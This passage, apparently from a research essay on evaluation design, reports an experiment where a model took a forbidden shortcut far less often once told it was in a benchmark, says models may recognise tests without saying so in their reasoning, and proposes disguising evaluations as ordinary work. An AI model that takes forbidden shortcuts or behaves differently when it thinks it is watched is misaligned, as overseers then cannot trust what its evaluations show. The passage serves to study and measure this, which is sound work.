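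A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that newer models may react to weaker cues. Adding one line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate at which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line also hinted at what the benchmark measured, so this is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result. Peralice tested a single environment over a couple of days and calls the findings very tentative.

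Reading a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test is an incomplete safeguard, because the model might recognise the test without writing that down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening.

The better protection is to make the test look like ordinary work. An agent could handle a day's deliveries for a museum, where lookups are a routine expense and only a few parcels are addressed to a curator whose name it has had to guess. The experimenter could run three versions of the task: one that doesn't mention testing, one that states that the task is an evaluation, and one that states that it measures whether the agent trusts its own guesses too much. If the agent pays for more lookups only when the prompt states the test's purpose, the version that doesn't mention testing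 gives the best estimate of D in ordinary use.
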